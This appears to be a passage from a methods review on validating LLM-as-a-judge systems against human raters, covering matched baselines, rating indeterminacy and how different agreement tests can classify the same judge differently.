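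The matched baseline can still mislead when researchers look only at disputed items. Suppose two people give opposite binary verdicts on every item in a selected group. Their agreement is 0% because of how the researchers chose the items, but a third rater must match one of them on each item, so the third rater's average agreement with them is 50%. The third rater looks better than both, even if all three are equally careful. The same thing happened with real ratings. On the code summaries whose content people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 above the matched baseline in both languages. He and colleagues then put a held-out person in the judge's place and selected items by how much the other two raters disagreed. The person's lead over the baseline was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same items.

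### Items with more than one acceptable rating

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that when items have more than one acceptable rating, validation depends on how researchers ask for ratings, how they combine them and which agreement statistic they use. These choices can change which judge seems best and what researchers conclude about the models it grades.

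The question raters are asked can reverse a ranking, as this invented example shows. Of 100 replies, 60 are clearly friendly or clearly unfriendly, and either label is acceptable for the other 40. When raters have to choose one label, a majority picks "friendly" for each of those 40.

| Judge | Errors on the 60 clear replies | Label for the other 40 | Agreement when people choose one label | Agreement when people mark every acceptable label |
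|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Unfriendly | 60% | 100% |
| B | 10 | Friendly | 90% | 90% |

If people must choose one label, judge B scores much higher despite making all the real errors. A matched human baseline wouldn't fix this, because the held-out person and the judge would both be scored against the same forced choices. Researchers would have to ask people which labels they consider acceptable.

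### Where the methods agree and conflict

Comparing the judge with one person at a time usually gives similar results to using a matched baseline. He et al. used both methods in nine comparisons, and the gap between judge and people never differed by more than 0.07 between the two. Either method would have prevented the mistaken claim that Mistral Large judged readability better than a student.

Some judges agree with people more than people agree with each other, and the methods classify these judges differently. Han and colleagues put them in a separate category and leave open whether the difference is good. Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues let them pass. That makes sense if people disagree mostly because of mistakes, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes should agree with them more. But if people disagree because they hold different opinions, a judge that always sides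 with the majority hides those differences. For studies of such differences, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test that also fails judges that raise agreement too much.

A small sample also has opposite effects in different methods. In the tests from Calderon and colleagues and from Omar and colleagues, a judge fails unless the data show that it is good enough, so having too few items makes failure more likely. The test from He and colleagues is for a difference between the judge and people, so having too few items makes the judge more likely to appear to match them. Han and colleagues do not account for sampling error when they classify a judge.

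The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also seem to conflict. It was significantly below people on all nine qualities in the table above, but it passed on 16 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used when they chose its best prompt. Different tasks and prompts probably explain much of this, and the allowance may explain some of it. For example, when GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explain a change, average alpha was 0.65 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.69 between two people, a statistically significant gap of 0.04. Replacing one of three people with GPT-4 affects two of the three pairs, so alpha for the panel would fall by about 0.027. The allowance would be a tenth of the distance from 0.69 to 1, or 0.031. With enough items, GPT-4 could therefore pass as a replacement for a person and still be measurably worse than one.
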